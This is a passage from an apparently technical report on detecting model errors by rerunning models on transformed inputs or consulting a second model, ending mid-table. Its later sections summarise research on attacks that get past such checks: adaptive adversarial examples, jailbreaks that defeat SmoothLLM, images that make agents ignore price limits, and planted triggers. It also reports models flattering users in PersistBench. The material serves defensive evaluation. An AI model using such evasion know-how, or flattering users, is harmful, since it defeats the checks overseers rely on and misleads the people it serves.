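The final choice of models should depend on measured errors. Kim and colleagues needed no new experiments for their multiple-choice results, because the leaderboards had already published each model's answer to each question. A user can compare a few candidates' published answers in the same way, then test the best candidates on labelled examples from the intended task.

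## Errors that survive every transformation

Rerunning a model on a transformed input misses an error when the model repeats its mistake, and some mistakes recur however the user alters the input. The check's *blind spot* is the set of inputs on which the model gives the same wrong answer to the original and to every transformed version in use. If a transformation should change the answer, a wrong answer counts as "the same" when it changes as the user expects. For example, if a model reads a bar as 40 instead of 30, and as 80 after the user doubles the data, the check misses the error because the answer doubled as expected.

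### The ceiling on comparing answers

Let b be the share of a model's errors that lie in the blind spot. Comparing answers can catch at most 1 − b of the errors, because a wrong answer that never changes looks the same as a correct one that never changes. In the earlier invented example, one rerun repeated 300 of the model's 500 errors. If other transformations would change 100 of those 300, the remaining 200 are in the blind spot. Then b is 0.4, and no way of scoring the disagreements can catch more than 300 errors.

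A new kind of transformation may lower b, but more runs of the same kind soon stop helping. In Ammann and Knight's model, the mean of qⁿ falls with each retry, but never below the share of failing inputs for which q = 1, meaning that every re-expressed version also fails.

The blind spot also limits AUROC. If the warning score rises with disagreement, an error in the blind spot ties with every correct answer that never changes and scores below every correct answer that does. Since a tie counts as half, AUROC is at most 1 − b/2, where b is the share of errors in the blind spot. It reaches that limit only if no correct answer ever changes. At b = 0.4, the limit is 0.8.

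Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often errors by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 persist when the question is altered. They took 200 questions from each of four finance datasets, three of professional exam questions and one requiring calculations from financial tables. They used up to ten types of change, including rewording, translation and reordering the options, and made three versions of each question for each type. Each comparison covered the original answer and the answers to those three versions. The original answer was wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 comparisons, and in 60% of those the agreement score was at least 0.8 out of 1.

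With four answers, one differing answer lowers this score to 0.59, so reaching 0.8 should require all four to match. Yet the paper reports identical answers in only 78% of these high-agreement errors. The other 271 errors match the number that came from the calculation questions, where the models wrote out a number instead of choosing an option. The test for identical answers probably didn't work on those questions, so b was close to 0.6 for a user who applied only one kind of change. The paper doesn't report b for a user who applied all ten, but it may be lower because an error that survives rewording might change in translation.

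Flagging every score below 0.8 would have caught 40% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correct answers. Of the remaining answers, 5.8% would have been wrong, compared with 8.7% without the check.

Independent models have a similar ceiling. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, defines a *shared-error floor* as the share of questions on which every model in a group gives the same wrong answer. If w is the probability that all M models are wrong, and s is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer, then

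shared-error floor = w × sᴹ

For four models from different developers, the floor was 0.4% on the competition problems in MATH-500, 3% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. The GPQA and MMLU-Pro figures may not be typical, because the models did surprisingly badly in this test. Their majority answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, whereas Ding measured 63% accuracy for one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a small sample.

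### Two partial escapes

A model may repeat a wrong answer with less confidence when the input changes. A graded comparison like the one Bahat and colleagues used can detect this drop in confidence even when the labels match.

Graded scores are less useful if the model is confident every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on two sets of questions and studied *self-consistent errors*, in which a model's main answer and 15 resampled answers were all wrong and meant the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. A score based on the model's own word probabilities did little better on self-consistent errors, at 0.46 to 0.63.

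A small network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations did much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. The model can therefore contain signs of an error that don't appear in its answers, but detecting them requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Adding the activations of a second model that had read the same answer raised AUROC in all eight tests, to between 0.81 and 0.93.

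A high graded score can also indicate an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason in writing first. A high probability for the answer indicated correctness when the model answered directly, but error when it reasoned first.

The other way to catch these errors is to use a transformation that should change the answer. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Removing the slide or replacing it with the wrong one had no detectable effect on SlideChat's accuracy and only a small effect on WSI-LLaVA's. A user who only reworded the questions could mistake stable answers for evidence that the model had used the slide. Swapping the slide exposes the problem, although some answers should stay the same because two slides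 can show the same condition.

Transforming the input doesn't expose an error that changes in step with it. If a model gives 400 grams of flour for a four-person recipe that needs 300, it will probably give 800 grams for eight people. The amount doubles as it should, so the check passes even though both answers are wrong.

### Why some errors never change

Some errors persist because the model learned something false in training. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) put the same questions to 16 older models in several formats. One question described a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. The base version of the same model also chose tetracycline in the original order, but gave other answers when the order changed.

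Most of the models' errors persisted on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, while many more changed on the medical questions in Med-HALT. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the difference to misconceptions on TruthfulQA and guessing on Med-HALT. However, they reordered the answer options on Med-HALT but only the worked examples before the question on TruthfulQA, and this milder change may explain part of the difference.

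Whether a second model catches a false belief depends on how widespread the belief is. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Popular myths are probably harder to catch, because the second model may have learned them too.

Wrong or biased training labels have a similar effect. Suppose inspectors overlooked one type of hairline crack when they labelled photographs of machine parts. A classifier trained on those labels will learn to pass parts with that type of crack, and it will also pass rotated and brightened copies of the photographs, which still show the crack. In Khanbayov and Kurban's chart experiment, for example, training a model on majority answers, some of them wrong, made agreement a less reliable sign of correctness. A second model will probably repeat the error if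 it learned from the same labels, but may catch it if other inspectors labelled its training data.

A model can also rely on a misleading cue that the transformation leaves in place. If every boat in the training photographs was on water, a classifier may label a car on a flooded street as a boat. The water remains when the user flips or brightens the picture. A second model trained on similar photographs may rely on the same cue, so one trained on more varied data is a better choice.

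For a language model, the cue can be stored information about the user. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether such information led models to flatter users or bring up irrelevant facts. On a subset of 50 samples, Gemini 3 Pro failed every test for flattery before and after rewording. GPT-5.2 failed 52% both times, though not necessarily on the same items. A second model that receives the same stored information may make the same mistake, so the user should also try removing that information.

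Missing information leaves the model to guess. If a doctor asks whether a tumour has grown but supplies only the latest scan, flipping the image or rewording the question cannot provide the earlier one. The model may say "no change" every time because that is the most common answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and standard tests reward such guesses over admitting uncertainty. A second model might guess differently, and the disagreement would signal a possible error, but it might also choose the most common answer. Supplying the missing scan would help more than adding a model.

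Sometimes a request is ambiguous, and the model's answer doesn't match what the user meant. A user who asks for a company's profit may want the figure after tax, while the model reports the figure before tax. Every rewording that doesn't specify which figure is wanted can produce the same unwanted number, and other models may report it too. The remedy is to define the task more precisely.

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce stable errors, because many classifiers have no way to reject an input. A digit classifier shown the letter S must output a digit, and it may output 5 for every shifted or slightly rotated copy. A second digit classifier would probably output 5 too. A classifier also trained on letters, or a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, would be a better check.

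Finally, someone may have tampered with the training data to plant a *trigger*, a pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. Suppose a small yellow square on a stop sign makes a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The square is still on the sign after the picture is shifted or brightened, and an attacker who knows which transformations the check uses can design a trigger that survives them. A separately trained model would normally read the sign correctly, unless its developers used the same tampered data or adapted the same base model.

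### Ding's audit of agreement

Ding examined whether agreement among a model's answers is a reliable sign of correctness. In the study, 53 students in a graduate computer science course each compared two set-ups, either two sizes of GPT-4.1, or GPT-4.1 mini answering directly and with written reasoning. They used science questions from GPQA and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 answers per question in each set-up, for a total of 265,000.

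For each student's run of a question, Ding recorded the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and whether that answer was right. The table shows the GPQA results:

| Model | Runs with agreement of at least 80% | Majority wrong in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with nano | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 62% | 36% |
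| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. Its majority answer was right in 48% of all runs, compared with 52% for mini on the same questions. The published figures imply that about 71% of GPT-4.1's wrong majority answers came from runs with at least 80% agreement, so a check that flagged only runs below 80% would have missed them.

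Many of these errors recurred between students. GPT-4.1 counted as confidently wrong when at least 80% of its answers were the same and no more than 30% were right. On 28% of GPQA questions, it was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question, and on 50% it was confidently wrong for at least one. However, only two or three students tested a typical question in each set-up, so "every student" is a weaker condition than it sounds.

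Ding also tested whether the models were agreeing on an option's letter rather than its content. On 48 GPQA questions, Ding shuffled the options twice and drew 50 answers for each order. The majority answer had the same content in every order on 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and only 35% for mini. Shuffling would therefore have exposed some errors that resampling missed. Both models also chose option D only 15% to 16% of the time, whatever it contained.

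Shuffling lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A preference for certain letters doesn't fully explain this, because each of the four letters was correct equally often in the original order. The models may have memorised some published questions, or the drop may be partly chance, since the confidence intervals for mini overlap.

A smaller test with three Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was slightly more accurate overall, the corresponding error rate was 20%. Each model answered each question only ten times, and Ding could not control the randomness of the answers.

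Comparing GPT-4.1 with a model from another provider would probably have caught most of its errors. On 46 questions that GPT-4.1 and Opus both answered, both were wrong on 12 and gave the same wrong answer on six. At its usual error rate, GPT-4.1 would have been wrong on about 24 of the 46, so a comparison with Opus would have missed about a quarter of its errors. Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 each shared ten wrong answers with GPT-4.1, so a comparison with either would have missed about 40%. Some of these shared errors may not be real. All four models chose D on one question whose official answer is B, and Ding suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

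The main audit used resampling, not transformed inputs. The students wrote their own prompts, so the wording varied between students but not within a run of 50 answers. They didn't record which model versions they used, although a repeat with versions from April 2025 again found higher agreement in GPT-4.1 without higher accuracy.

### Results on newer models

These models are now old, and newer ones make fewer errors. In the finance test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were wrong in only 5.8% of the high-agreement comparisons. But those comparisons still contained 60% of their errors, not far below the 71% for GPT-4.1 on much harder questions. Tan and colleagues found a similar trend in older models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

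Written reasoning may have the same effect, a question that Ding left open. Althoubi compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, using eight answers per question. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For Qwen3-32B, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. The result held when Althoubi counted only questions that both modes often got wrong. Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions with fewer than half the answers right from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model can therefore be much more accurate even though resampling is a poorer check on its remaining errors.

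Some errors by strong models do not recur when the model answers the same question again. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the few errors leading models made on a 77-question law school admission test recurred in all five samples, but its figures include exceptions. Claude Opus 4 got five questions wrong on the first attempt, and a vote among five answers corrected two of them. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro first got about 25 wrong, and the vote corrected 14 of them but made three correct answers wrong.

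### Errors the model makes with certainty

A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when it can produce the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right all six times it was asked directly. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction, such as a request for accuracy or a hesitant plea for help. The models got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked directly, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

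Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues then measured the models' certainty from word probabilities and semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, between 9% and 43% were above this threshold. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, had earlier found 10% to 40% with two other introductions. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

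These high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors did. On Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under two prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Overlap is the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either. Still, most high-certainty errors under one prompt were not high-certainty under the other.

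None of these errors survives every possible rewording, because the model answered correctly when asked directly. A user who tries only a few similar prompts might still miss them. A second model may help, since two models that both knew the answers seldom went wrong on the same questions. Their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, though that range covers errors at every level of certainty.

Errors on questions the model can't answer at all are probably more likely to persist. In the initial test, the models were right all six times or wrong all six times on about 95% of questions, so resampling rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The wrong answers may still have differed, in which case comparing them would have revealed an error.

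### Estimating the blind spot

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring these persistent errors on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field. A user can do this in five steps:

1. Collect known errors from the intended task, and have an expert check each one.
2. Prepare the transformations and remove any that change the question unintentionally.
3. Run every transformation on every error, and compare each answer with the original wrong one.
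4. Count the errors that never change, and divide by the total to estimate b.
5. Sort the surviving errors by cause, and run any candidate second model on them.

A collection of errors built from past alarms will make b look too low, because an error found when two runs disagreed can't be in the blind spot of the check that found it. Labeling a random sample of the model's answers, including those that raised no alarm, is safer. If errors are rare, the user can add some from customer complaints or later corrections, but these are more likely to include obvious mistakes than subtle ones.

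For the second step, a user can adapt the filters in Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Same Question, Different Answers*. They discarded any rewording that shared at least 80% of its words with the original question, because it might change too little. A language model then checked that the original and the rewording asked for the same information, and an entailment model checked that each implied the other. Human reviewers agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs.

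Faghih and colleagues also turned off the random choice of words, so that any change in the answer came from the rewording. If a user can't do that, some answers will change by chance. Repeating the original question the same number of times shows how many errors would have changed without any transformation.

The user should count the errors that survive each transformation and the errors that survive all of them. Suppose 60 of 100 errors survive rewording, 45 of those also survive shuffling the options, and 40 of those 45 also survive translation. The estimate of b is then 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 31% to 50%. Translation caught only five errors that the other two missed, so it may not justify its extra runs and false alarms.

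Sorting the 40 surviving errors by cause shows which remedy to try. If 15 come from an ambiguous instruction, rewriting the instruction may correct them without any check. If 10 come from missing documents, the user can supply the documents. The other 15 might come from something false the model learned, and a second model that contradicts 12 of them would reduce the missed errors from 15 to 3. A different second model might contradict only 2, even if it is more accurate overall.

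## Deliberate attacks on the check

The error rates so far describe accidental mistakes, but an attacker can choose the input. A check that catches 99% of accidental errors may be good enough for most users, but an attacker needs only one error that it misses. An attacker who privately tries 300 inputs that the model gets wrong, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past the check, has a 95% chance of finding one that does. In Ammann and Knight's terms, the attacker looks for inputs where q, the probability that an altered input fails too, is close to 1.

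An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Unlike a planted trigger, it requires no access to the model's training data. How well a check resists such inputs depends on what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works.

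### Attackers who know about the flip

Comparing a model's outputs for an image and its flipped copy detects simple attacks better than it detects accidental errors. Bahat and colleagues tested the check on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. The check's AUROC was 0.966 for images altered by an attacker who didn't know about it, and 0.823 for accidental errors.

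An attacker who knows about the check can get past it almost every time. In the next test, the attacker tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, and the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary images. Pixel values run from 0 to 255:

| Attacker | Transformation | Attacks that got past | Average change per pixel | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the check | Flip | 2% | 0.75 | 12.4 |
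| Fully informed | Flip | 100% | 1.64 | 18.5 |
| Fully informed | Slight zoom | 97% | 1.71 | 20.2 |
| Fully informed | Small shift | 93% | 1.20 | 16.3 |
| Fully informed, check retuned | Flip | 53% | 7.54 | 51.5 |
| Fully informed, check retuned | Slight zoom | 55% | 6.84 | 47.5 |
| Fully informed, check retuned | Small shift | 84% | 4.17 | 31.8 |

At first, the informed attacker needed only slightly larger changes than the unaware attacker, and people still could not see them. Bahat and colleagues then lowered the temperature in the softmax formula from 1 to about 0.15, so the comparison depended mainly on the few most probable classes. The informed attacker knew the new setting but succeeded less often, and its successful attacks on the flip check changed the image about ten times as much as the unaware attacker's had. People could often see these changes, but that helps only if someone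 looks at the image.

The retuned check may also be weaker than these figures suggest. Bahat and colleagues designed the attack on their own check, so a better attack might succeed more often. When the informed attacker would accept any wrong label, the average change needed was 1.4, which people would not easily notice. The paper doesn't report how often this attack succeeded, and it treats the case as less interesting because ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Confusing two breeds may be harmless, but any wrong label could matter in a task with a few very different classes.

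### Stronger attacks on transformed inputs

Defences that pass their designers' own tests often fail when someone else attacks them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences, most of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially weakened all 13. Three of them work much like rerunning a model on a transformed input.

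The first defense compares a classifier's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies of that image. Its designers reported that it detected 71% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but it detected none of the new attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. The defense relied on noise changing the scores of adversarial examples more than those of ordinary images. That was true of the examples that standard attacks produced, but the new attacks produced examples whose scores were as stable as those of ordinary images.

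The second defence combines a similar noise test with a test for answers that are suspiciously hard to change. The new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet without triggering the detector. The third defence, for speech recognition, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The attack got past it every time, and the median change needed to the sound rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

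Choosing the transformations at random might seem safer, because the attacker can't predict them. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested a system that applies random changes to several copies of an image and averages the class probabilities. They first tuned the transformations to make the system as robust as they could:

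| Images | Accuracy without an attack | Under the usual attack | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 89% | 71% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 34% | 30% |

Testing the Imagenette system only with the usual attack would have made it seem fairly secure. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most defences of this kind lack enough randomness to resist even standard attacks. However, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the averaged answer, so comparing the answers across copies might still have caught some of the attacks.

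Language models have a similar defence called SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt. It aims to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has prohibited. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one well-known attack to below 1%, and that an adaptive version of the attack did no better. But a different attack, in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against SmoothLLM, compared with 92% against the undefended model. According to the paper, this is because earlier attacks depend on particular keywords, which the random changes damage, while the new one depends on the prompt's meaning. If so, rewording may not help either, since a good rewording keeps the meaning.

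The problem also affects defences that don't transform the input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Inputs that fool two models

A second model doesn't guarantee protection if the attacker has full access to both models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of networks trained to differ from one another and reduced its accuracy from 48% to 0%. They also reduced the accuracy of a vote among three networks with different numerical precision to 1.5%. Comparing the networks' answers might have caught some of these attacks.

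An attacker who has a copy of the first model and knows the transformations can test inputs against a transformed rerun. But the attacker often doesn't have the second model, and to get past it has to rely on *transfer*, in which an input designed to fool one model also fools another.

Pictures altered to fool some vision-language models can often fool others. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues used five openly available models to alter 1,000 pictures so that other models would describe a different, chosen picture. No pixel value changed by more than 16. The altered pictures fooled six commercial models 75.0% of the time on average, and five newer ones 66.7% of the time. The rates for the newer models ranged from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

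The same pictures fooled GPT-5.5 69.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 82.2% of the time, so at least 51.8% fooled both. Each picture targeted the same false description in both models, so a user who compared their descriptions could miss many of these attacks, even though the models come from different companies.

Transforming the pictures did not reliably stop the attack either. In a smaller test with 100 pictures per model, Jia and colleagues applied six defences that process the image before the model sees it. The average success rate fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. It was 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after the most effective defence, a neural network that tries to remove adversarial changes. If they used the same pictures throughout, these figures set a minimum for the repeat rate:

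| Original model | Second run | Attacks that also fooled the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models | Same model, JPEG compression | At least 77% |
| Six commercial models | Same model, most effective defence | At least 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | At least 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | At least 63% |

Neither check has a clear advantage against this attack. Its designers built it to transfer between models and to be robust to changes in brightness and colour, but they didn't test it on flipped images.

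The measure of success was also lenient. A language model scored how closely the description of the altered picture matched that of the target, and a score of 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, with a threshold of 0.9, a similar attack succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time, depending on the commercial model. A deceptive picture can cause harm without such a close match, so the rates at 0.9 may understate the danger.

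Transfer is less common when the attacker works from only one model. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied images that make AI agents ignore price limits. Images made using one open model fooled GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, compared with 41% when two models were used and 45% when four were used. The paper calls these figures rounded and only indicative. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images made using a single open model bypassed the safety training of three older commercial models 17% to 35% of the time.

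Transfer also depends on what the models have in common. Many vision-language models use a version of CLIP as their *image encoder*, the part that converts a picture into numbers. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on the reference CLIP encoder but 39% to 52% on three others. A second model with a different encoder may therefore be a better check.

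Different models can also be vulnerable to different attacks. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested one fixed set of deceptive inputs on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were highly resistant to the method that worked best on almost all the others, but particularly vulnerable to another that worked less well on the open models. A second model can expose an attack in such cases, but an attacker who knows both models can choose a method that works on both.

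Deceptive text transfers too. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of up to 46.7% on GPT-4.1 and 18.7% on the newer GPT-5. Some attacks failed because a separate filter blocked the response after the model had begun to produce it. The success rates measure how often a model produced prohibited content, so they don't directly show how often two models would give the same wrong answer.

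### Encoding data so that an injected value cannot agree

Data diversity can guarantee detection of some attacks on ordinary software. Knight later studied this at the University of Virginia with Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (2008). Their *N-variant system* runs two or more variants of a program on the same input. Each variant encodes certain data differently, and the system raises an alarm if the variants behave differently.

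They applied this to user IDs, the numbers that an operating system uses to decide what a program may do. On Unix systems, user 0 is the administrator, so an attacker who can overwrite a stored user ID with 0 may gain control of the computer. Variant A stores user IDs normally. Variant B flips 31 of the 32 binary digits, so it stores the administrator's ID as 2,147,483,647. The system decodes each variant's number before using it and checks that the results match:

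| Situation | Stored in A | Stored in B | Decoded in A | Decoded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine administrator | 0 | 2,147,483,647 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker injects 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,147,483,647 |
| Attacker injects 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | 0 |

The attacker can send only one input, which puts the same number into both variants. The decoded values then differ, whatever the number is. Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues call this the *disjointedness property*. If A(x) and B(x) are the decoded values of a stored number x, then

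A(x) ≠ B(x) for every x

The guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy, so the attacker may know both codes. It does depend on several conditions:

- The variants must process the attacker's input identically before it reaches the decoder. Otherwise, one input could become two different stored numbers that decode to the same value.
- Genuine user IDs must reach each variant in the right code. The system therefore keeps two versions of the password file, because encoding the numbers as the program reads them might give an attacker a way to have false values encoded too.
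- The attacker must replace the whole number. Variant B leaves the highest binary digit unchanged because the operating system treats negative numbers specially, so an attack that altered only that digit would go undetected. The designers considered such an attack unlikely.

Protecting the Apache web server required 73 changes to its source code. Running two variants reduced the data served per second by 13% under a light load and 58% under a heavy one. The guarantee covers only attacks that inject user IDs. If a programming mistake makes both variants give the wrong person access, their decoded values will match and the system will raise no alarm.

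Ordinary image and text transformations lack the disjointedness property. The N-variant system encodes genuine data separately for each variant, but the attacker's number bypasses the encoding. In a transformed rerun, the attacker's changes are already in the image when the user flips it, so the flipped copy contains them too. The system has no separate, trusted version of the image for comparison.

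Comparing a model's labels for an original image and a transformed copy cannot guarantee that every attack is caught, because some images must produce matching labels or the check would raise an alarm on every correct answer. A genuine photograph of a speed limit sign should produce "speed limit" in both runs, and an attacker who wants that label can look for an altered stop sign that does the same. Bahat and colleagues point out that an attacker could get past any such detector by replacing the image with a genuine one from another class, though a person would easily notice the switch.

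A second model has the same limitation, because two good models must also agree on genuine images. It can't rule out matching wrong answers, but it can make an attack harder if the attacker can't test inputs on it and few inputs that deceive the first model also deceive the second.

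## Choosing a check for a given budget

A transformed rerun seems cheap because nobody has to build another model. But that is only one of several costs, and the others can make the rerun the more expensive check:

| Cost | Transformed rerun | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Choosing and testing the transformations | Training or licensing a model, then testing it |
| Memory | Little beyond what the first model uses | Space for a second set of weights, unless another company hosts it |
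| Runs per item | One per altered copy, plus any runs that write and filter rewordings | One per answer |
| Delay | The extra runs often follow one another | The second model can run alongside the first |
| Energy | The extra runs | The extra runs, and often more hardware |
| Confidentiality | The data stay where they are | The data may go to another company |
| False alarms | Staff time to review them | Staff time to review them |

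Reviewing alarms can cost more than all the computation. In the invented example with 10,000 items, suppose each model run costs one cent and each review costs one dollar. The extra runs cost $100 for either check. Reviews cost $485 for the rerun's 485 alarms and $730 for the second model's 730. The second model therefore costs $245 more and catches 150 more errors, or $1.63 for each additional error.

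If a missed error costs $20, catching those 150 errors saves $3,000, so the second model leaves the user $2,755 better off per 10,000 items. At that rate, a second network that cost $50,000 to build would pay for itself after about 180,000 items.

### Embedded cameras and hosted language models

A car or drone that uses a second network to check its vision system must run that network on board, which takes memory and power, and someone must first train it. Wakigami and colleagues measured some of these requirements on small single-board computers. One board sent out images of digits, one or two boards classified them, and another compared the results. In the *shared* design, one board classified both the original and the shifted image. In the *parallel* design, each version had its own board. Those two boards held copies of the same network, so the experiment measured the resources needed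 to host a second model but not the errors a different model would catch.

| | Shared (one classifying board) | Parallel (two classifying boards) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time, images at regular intervals | 0.093 s | 0.310 s |
| Mean response time, images at random intervals | 0.118 s | 1.772 s |
| Pairs compared, regular intervals | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Pairs compared, random intervals | 66.4% | 99.4% |
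| Average power, whole system | 8.96 W | 12.03 W |

A single input took 0.044 seconds at regular intervals and 0.059 seconds at random intervals. Each design used about 3 watts per board, so the shared design saved power by using one fewer board.

The parallel design was slower because images had to wait for their partners. A board needed only about 0.036 seconds to classify an image, but the two versions arrived separately, as they would from two cameras, and one stream could run ahead of the other. When images arrived at random intervals, both designs took about 0.07 seconds, measured from the arrival of the later image in each pair. The shared design avoided most of the waiting by discarding images. After classifying an original, it skipped any further originals until it found a shifted image, which lost a third of the pairs.

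Makino, Phung-Duc and Machida predicted in *A Queueing Analysis of Multi-model Multi-input Machine Learning Systems* that a shared design would handle at most two thirds of its inputs when both streams are equally fast. A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose each stream delivers λ images per second at random times and classification takes almost no time. The first image arrives after 1/(2λ) seconds on average. The system then waits another 1/λ seconds for an image from the other stream and discards whatever else arrives. Each comparison therefore takes 3/(2λ) seconds on average, so the system makes 2λ/3 comparisons per second, which is two thirds of each stream's rate.

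A device that flips or shifts its own images has neither problem, because it can make the copy as soon as the original arrives. Running the original and then the copy on one of these boards would take about 0.072 seconds, compared with 0.036 seconds on two boards. One board could then check about 14 images per second, instead of classifying 28 without a check. A camera that takes ten images per second would need no extra hardware for the rerun. One that takes 20 would need a second board anyway, and the rerun would only avoid having to obtain another network. Hardware that processes several copies together can reduce the delay, as it did for Latifi's object detector.

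The costs are different for a language model that the user reaches over the internet. A call to a rival model of similar price costs about as much as another call to the first, and the rival's developer has already paid for the training. Rewording the question can cost more, because it takes one call to write the rewording, another to check that it has the same meaning, and a third to answer it. These calls have to run one after another, whereas a second model can answer the original question at the same time as the first.

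If the rerun in the invented example needs three calls per item, its runs cost $300 instead of $100. The second model then costs $45 more in total, or 30 cents for each additional error it catches. Rewording is cheaper for a user who asks the same kind of question thousands of times, because one person can write and check a few versions of the template in advance. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't require a model to write anything.

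If data can't go to another company, for example because of a contract or privacy law, the user can run an openly available model in-house, which brings back the hosting costs. These costs depend on more than the number of parameters. Mixtral-8x7B, which Xue and colleagues found especially effective as a second model on very small budgets, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, so it computes about as fast as a much smaller model but still needs memory for all its weights.

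### Using both checks

A user can run both checks and review any item that either one flags. In the invented example, the rerun misses 300 of the 500 errors and the second model misses 150. If the rerun misses all of those 150, the two together catch 350 errors, no more than the second model alone. If it misses none of them, they catch all 500. If their misses are independent, 500 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 90 errors get past both checks, and they catch the other 410.

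The number of false alarms is between 380 and 665, depending on how often the two checks raise them on the same items. If false alarms are independent too, the total is 654, which is 274 more than with the second model alone. At the prices above, with one run per rerun, the table shows what a user who already has the second model would pay for the errors that the rerun adds:

| Errors missed by both | Errors caught together | Added by the rerun | Cost per added error |
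|---|---|---|---|
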